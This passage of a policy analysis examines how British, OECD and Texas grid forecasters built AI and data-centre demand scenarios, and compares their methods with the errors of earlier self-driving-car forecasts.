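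Speeds so far broadly match the table, with chatbots and code spreading fastest and cars among the slowest. This is weaker support than it seems, because anyone choosing the four features in 2026 already knows how these cases turned out. The measures also differ, so a chatbot's weekly users can't be directly compared with a robotaxi's miles. A fairer test would be to rate uses that have barely begun, such as AI that files tax returns or supervises a factory, and check the ratings in five years.

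### A sample of one

Christiano thought that people who inferred from self-driving cars that reliability would hold back AI in general were relying too heavily on one example. Litman's comparison with air bags and hybrid cars had a similar weakness, because the forecast depended on which earlier technology he chose. This criticism applies less to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also draw on electricity, computers, the internet and their list of about 50 decision tools. But people had to put all of those technologies to use. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, agrees that spread is often slow but argues that AI may change human life more than any technology before it.

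People disagree even about how long self-driving cars have taken to develop and spread. Karpathy starts from a self-driving truck that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1986, and says the process is not near its end because people still need driving licences. Narayanan and Kapoor count more than two decades, and Patel spoke of one decade. Counting from Karpathy's perfect ride to the opening of Waymo's service to the public gives about six years. AI's spread also looks very fast if counted from ChatGPT's release in 2022, but slow if counted from the first chatbots of the 1960s.

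The pace also changed over time. Waymo's driverless mileage grew nearly fivefold a year between 2020 and 2024, so a planner who looked at the missed promises in 2020 and assumed progress would stay slow would have badly underestimated it. Extending that growth rate from 2024 would have produced a forecast of about 900 million miles a year by late 2026, roughly four times Waymo's actual pace.

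## Do today's government scenarios for AI avoid these errors?

Today's scenarios avoid some of these errors. Transport planners often copied other people's dates, confused one kind of share with another, and rarely decided in advance what would make them revise a plan. Officials who wrote AI scenarios in 2026 named no arrival date and mostly separated what AI can do from how much people use it, but they set no dates for reviewing their work. In Texas, where forecasts of data centres' electricity use already affect which power lines get built, the grid operator filed a figure that its chief executive thought too high.

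### How officials built the scenarios

Britain published its first official AI scenarios in April 2025, in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*. The office, which works for the government's chief scientific adviser, had written them in 2023 with more than 70 experts. Its staff chose five uncertainties and described two extremes for each, which gives 32 combinations. They dropped those that made no sense, leaving 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative.

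The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced that set in June 2026. It uses the same method but has a rewritten evidence base, and it separates job losses from adoption in response to reviewers' comments. Four months earlier, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) had published scenarios for the OECD in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

| | British scenarios | OECD scenarios |
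|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 13 departments and public bodies, 16 outside reviewers | 9 interviewed experts and a review group |
| What varies | Capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses, global cooperation | Capability only, in nine categories |
| Number | 5 | 4, with 8 variants |
| Horizon | 2030, with notes on 2040 | 2030 |
| Probabilities | None | None |
| Purpose | Testing policies across government | Informing governments' policies |

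Hobbs and colleagues thought the future of AI too uncertain to assign probabilities. The British staff left likelihoods out of their scope, arguing that more data cannot remove this kind of uncertainty. The OECD paper does give a hint about which outcomes are more likely. The experts mostly expected something between the two middle scenarios, "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", but had little confidence in their predictions.

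A four-year horizon makes both sets of scenarios easier to check than a 20-year transport plan, but it is too short for some decisions that depend on AI, such as where to build power lines.

### The Texas forecast

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for most of the state. In April 2026 it forecast that peak demand would reach about 368 gigawatts (GW) in 2032, more than four times the record of 85.5 GW set in August 2023 (ERCOT, 2026). One gigawatt serves about 200,000 homes on a hot summer day (Texas Public Radio, 2026).

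ERCOT had followed new state requirements, under which utilities reported the large customers that hoped to connect, such as data centres. Its officials doubted the result at once, and Utility Dive quoted the chief executive, Pablo Vegas, calling it "higher than expected future load growth". The long-term forecast put the summer 2026 peak at about 112 GW, while ERCOT's short-range projection was 90.5 to 98 GW. Demand reached a record 91 GW on 22 July, Utility Dive reported in September. That was just within the short-range projection, but the long-term forecast was 23 per cent too high in its first summer.

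The size of the requests shows how speculative they were. By late July, large customers had asked to connect about 498 GW in Texas. Hobbs and colleagues estimate that the entire United States uses 477 GW on average, of which all its data centres use about 20 GW.

ERCOT's *Proposal to Adjust 2026 Long-Term Load Forecast* (2026) offered the state regulator two ways to discount them:

- **Past completion rates.** ERCOT would check how many of the computing projects due to be running by March 2026 had actually connected, and scale down the new requests accordingly.
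- **Vetted requests.** ERCOT would count only projects that passed the checks in Batch Zero, its first joint study of large customers' requests.

Anyone can try a crude version of the first method. The April forecast implied a 2026 peak 26.5 GW above the old record, and the actual peak was 5.5 GW above it, about a fifth as much. If a fifth of the growth forecast for 2032 also arrived, the peak would be

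85.5 + 0.21 × 282 = 145 GW.

One summer is weak evidence, because weather affects the peak and most of the large projects are still to come. But ERCOT had reached a similar figure before. RTO Insider's *ERCOT* (2025) reported a forecast, scaled down using historical data, of 60 GW of extra demand by 2031, or about 145 GW when added to the old record.

ERCOT recommended the second method because the Batch Zero study would lead to a plan for actual power lines, and because the industry had examined its criteria more closely. The regulator agreed on 18 June. According to ERCOT (2026), commissioners said this grounded planning in actual numbers.

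The checks removed most of the requests. ERCOT (2026) set aside 274 GW because the projects had no qualifying engineering study, and another 20 GW because nobody had submitted a model of how the equipment would behave on the grid. About 205 GW remained. Of this, 114 GW would get only as much power as the joint study finds the grid can supply. Roughly 65 GW appears to have qualified as "base load", which gets its full request and is the only category the new forecast uses. The remaining 25 GW was still undecided.

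On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered ERCOT to verify data-centre projects before moving any of them forward, according to ERCOT's *Update Regarding Batch Zero Timelines and Processes* (2026). ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) explained later that month that the order had delayed the final classification and the forecast that depends on it. The regulator had already let ERCOT skip its May report on power reserves and its 2026 transmission plan. Discounting by completion rates would probably have produced a usable figure sooner, because the data ran only to March.

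Meanwhile, Cobler (2026), in *ERCOT forecasts energy demand to double in six years*, reported a doubling by 2032, which would be about 180 GW. Utility Dive gave ERCOT's long-term forecast as 154 GW by 2035. The April figure was about twice the forecast Cobler reported and more than twice the one in Utility Dive.

### Five questions for each exercise

The table rates the three exercises on points where transport planners went wrong. The ratings are judgements, and the rest of the section gives the evidence for them.

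| Question | British scenarios | OECD scenarios | Texas forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it separate capability from use? | Mostly | Yes, by leaving use out | It forecasts neither |
| Does it say which share it means? | Partly | It gives no shares | Yes, since June |
| Does it name obstacles that people could observe? | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Does it state warning signs and a review date? | No | A measure, but no date | Mostly |
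| Does it rely on parties that gain? | A little | Hardly | Heavily, now with checks |

### What AI can do and how much people use it

The British staff scored each uncertainty from 1 to 5. They also compared the speed of AI's spread with earlier technologies.

| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Job losses | Spreads as fast as | Firms that adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Electricity, early 1900s | A small proportion |
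| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | The internet, early 2000s | A sizeable minority |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Smartphones, 2010s | About half |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Nothing before it | The majority |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Nothing before it | Most |

In the Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, AI is equally capable, but people use it to very different degrees. The Bay Area's planners had no such pair of scenarios, and their models could not show what would happen if self-driving cars worked but few people used them. The British staff were also more careful with analogies than Litman, who chose mostly car technologies that spread slowly. They compared three of their scenarios with technologies that spread at very different speeds. In the other two, AI spreads faster than any earlier technology.

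The scenarios still left out capable AI that spreads slowly, a combination familiar from self-driving cars. In every scenario where capability scores 3 or more, adoption scores at least 4. Robotaxis have carried the public without drivers since 2020, but they are still a tiny share of American cars. The staff explained that they expected people to trust more reliable systems and find more uses for them. They acknowledged that legal, cultural or organisational barriers could still slow the spread of strong AI.

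This gap affects the one detailed example of a department using the scenarios. Staff at the Department of Health and Social Care took advanced AI as given because they were asking how the health system would deploy and govern it. They chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, all with adoption scores of 4 or 5. Unless they lowered those scores when adapting the scenarios, they did not test a health service that has access to excellent AI but hardly uses it. They should have included this case, because medicine is one of the fields most like driving.

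Hobbs and colleagues avoided the problem by describing only what AI could do. They noted that fast technical progress might come with slow public adoption, or slow progress with fast adoption. They also measured progress separately in different fields, using the length of task AI could complete, counted in the time a person would need. That length had been doubling about every 7 months for software and every 20 months for Tesla's driving system. A planner who saw both rates would be less likely to assume that a breakthrough with chatbots means cars will soon drive themselves.

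However, the measure is a poor guide to when a system is good enough to use, because it counts a task as within reach if AI succeeds half the time, which is 0.3 nines of reliability. Requiring success 80 per cent of the time, which is still only 0.7 nines, cut the length of software tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5 could manage from 137 minutes to 26.

### Which share?

The British evidence includes separate figures for the share of firms using AI and the share of employees using it. About one in four British firms use AI, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. If those firms were of average size, fewer than about one in 12 of all employees would use AI at work, but the true upper limit is higher because large firms are more likely to use AI. Someone who heard only "one in four" could overestimate AI's role in the economy, just as readers of some transport plans mistook a share of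 car sales for a share of all cars.

The scenarios themselves are vaguer. Augmented Growth and Take-Off both score 4 for adoption, but about half of firms use AI in the first and most do in the second. In Slow Burn, only a small proportion of firms have "successfully integrated" AI by 2030. That can't mean the same as using it unless many firms stop using it. Anyone checking the scenarios in 2030 will first have to decide which measure of adoption the staff meant.

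The scores can't be compared across editions either, because the staff define each scale relative to the present. A capability score of 1 still means AI much better than today's, so this set, unlike the OECD's, has no scenario in which progress stops.

In Texas the equivalent confusion was between the electricity that customers request, the amount the grid agrees to supply and the amount they actually use. ERCOT's *Long-Term Hourly Peak Demand and Energy Forecast* (2025) already distinguished some of these by listing signed contracts separately from letters from company officers. Batch Zero's categories go further, because only requests that have passed the checks enter the forecast. Even approved customers may use less than they are allowed. Four groups of large users could together disconnect more than 3,200 megawatts during a fault, but only if they grew to their full approved size.

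### Obstacles that people could observe

Transport planners listed many obstacles without saying how anyone would know which one was holding self-driving cars back. Hobbs and colleagues did better by giving evidence for and against each scenario and putting dates on some limits. The computing power used to train models to reason had been growing about tenfold a year, and they expected that growth to slow in 2026, when reasoning training would be using all the computing power available for training. They expected electricity to begin limiting training around 2030, when the largest training run might need 6 GW.

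The British staff listed conditions that must hold for AI to spread widely and replace many workers. The supply of AI chips has to keep growing exponentially, AI has to become much cheaper than an employee, and Britain has to keep its access to foreign models. People can monitor all three, but the staff set no thresholds for them and recommended further modelling instead.

The scenarios also leave out any new action by the British government, so that departments can use them to test their own policies. That is a sensible reason, but government action was a major obstacle for robotaxis. California suspended Cruise's permits in 2023 and banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026. A department that uses the scenarios has to add such events itself.

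*Texas hits new peak demand record, but supply constraints will limit growth* (Wilden, 2026) reported an estimate by the consultancy Ascend Analytics that more than 80 per cent of new large customers in Texas would have no matching power generation by 2030. Counting the power plants that open by then would test the estimate. It also suggests that a forecast based on requests for power could be too high even if every data-centre company intended to build.

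### Warning signs and review dates

The British staff left it to departments to identify warning signs. In their guidance, they tell readers to ask how they would know which future was approaching and what they would need to measure. They also set no date for the next edition. The first scenarios were about two years old when published and were replaced 14 months later, which is still faster than the four or five years between transport plans. An annex shows how each new scenario differs from its closest predecessor, which Litman's readers would have found useful.

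The OECD's task lengths could serve as a warning sign, but AI progress has already outpaced them. Under "Progress Stalls", AI would be limited to software tasks of about 4 hours in 2030. The British report, however, cites METR's estimate that the best models could do 12-hour tasks by February 2026, the month the OECD paper came out. Even in the OECD's fastest scenario, starting from GPT-5 in August 2025, the best models would not have reached 12 hours until about November 2026.

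This applies only to software, and to tasks that AI completes half the time, so it doesn't rule out a stall in robotics or social skills. But it shows why scenarios need a review date. Hobbs and colleagues used information up to October 2025, and a reader in late 2026 has no indication that one of their four scenarios is out of date. The British report is also inconsistent about the pace of progress. An annex gives a doubling time for task lengths of about seven months, but the report's increase from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026 means doubling about every three.

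ERCOT has the clearest dates. It must publish the Batch Zero results by 9 April 2027, and it has proposed accepting a new batch of requests every year. Its rules also specify what evidence triggers action, since a project without the required documents by the deadline drops out of the batch. The National Academies researchers found no transport agency with a similar threshold.

### Who supplies the numbers

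The Texas forecast relied most on parties that gain from it. Data-centre developers want a place in the queue, and utilities generally earn a return on the lines they build, so neither loses much if the forecast is too high. Other customers may have to pay for unused lines. Batch Zero makes speculative requests more expensive by requiring developers to pay for studies and engineering models first, but it doesn't remove those incentives.

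Hobbs and colleagues interviewed eight academics and one researcher from Britain's AI Security Institute but nobody from an AI company, though some of their test scores come from OpenAI's announcements. The British staff's reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and Francesca Rossi of IBM, who have both inside knowledge and a stake in the subject. The staff relied on official surveys for the share of firms using AI. Few transport agencies had such a good independent source, since nobody yet used the cars.

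The official exercises are also less independent than they appear, because they share people and evidence. Yoshua Bengio, one of the OECD's nine experts, chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. The OECD paper contributed to that report, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* page, and the British staff cite the report. The AI Security Institute helped to write the British scenarios, and their reviewers include a Hamish Hobbs, who is almost certainly the OECD paper's lead author. Both teams also rely on METR's estimates of the length of tasks that AI can complete. A planner should therefore count the two sets' agreement that AI could do most remote office work by 2030 as little more than one opinion.
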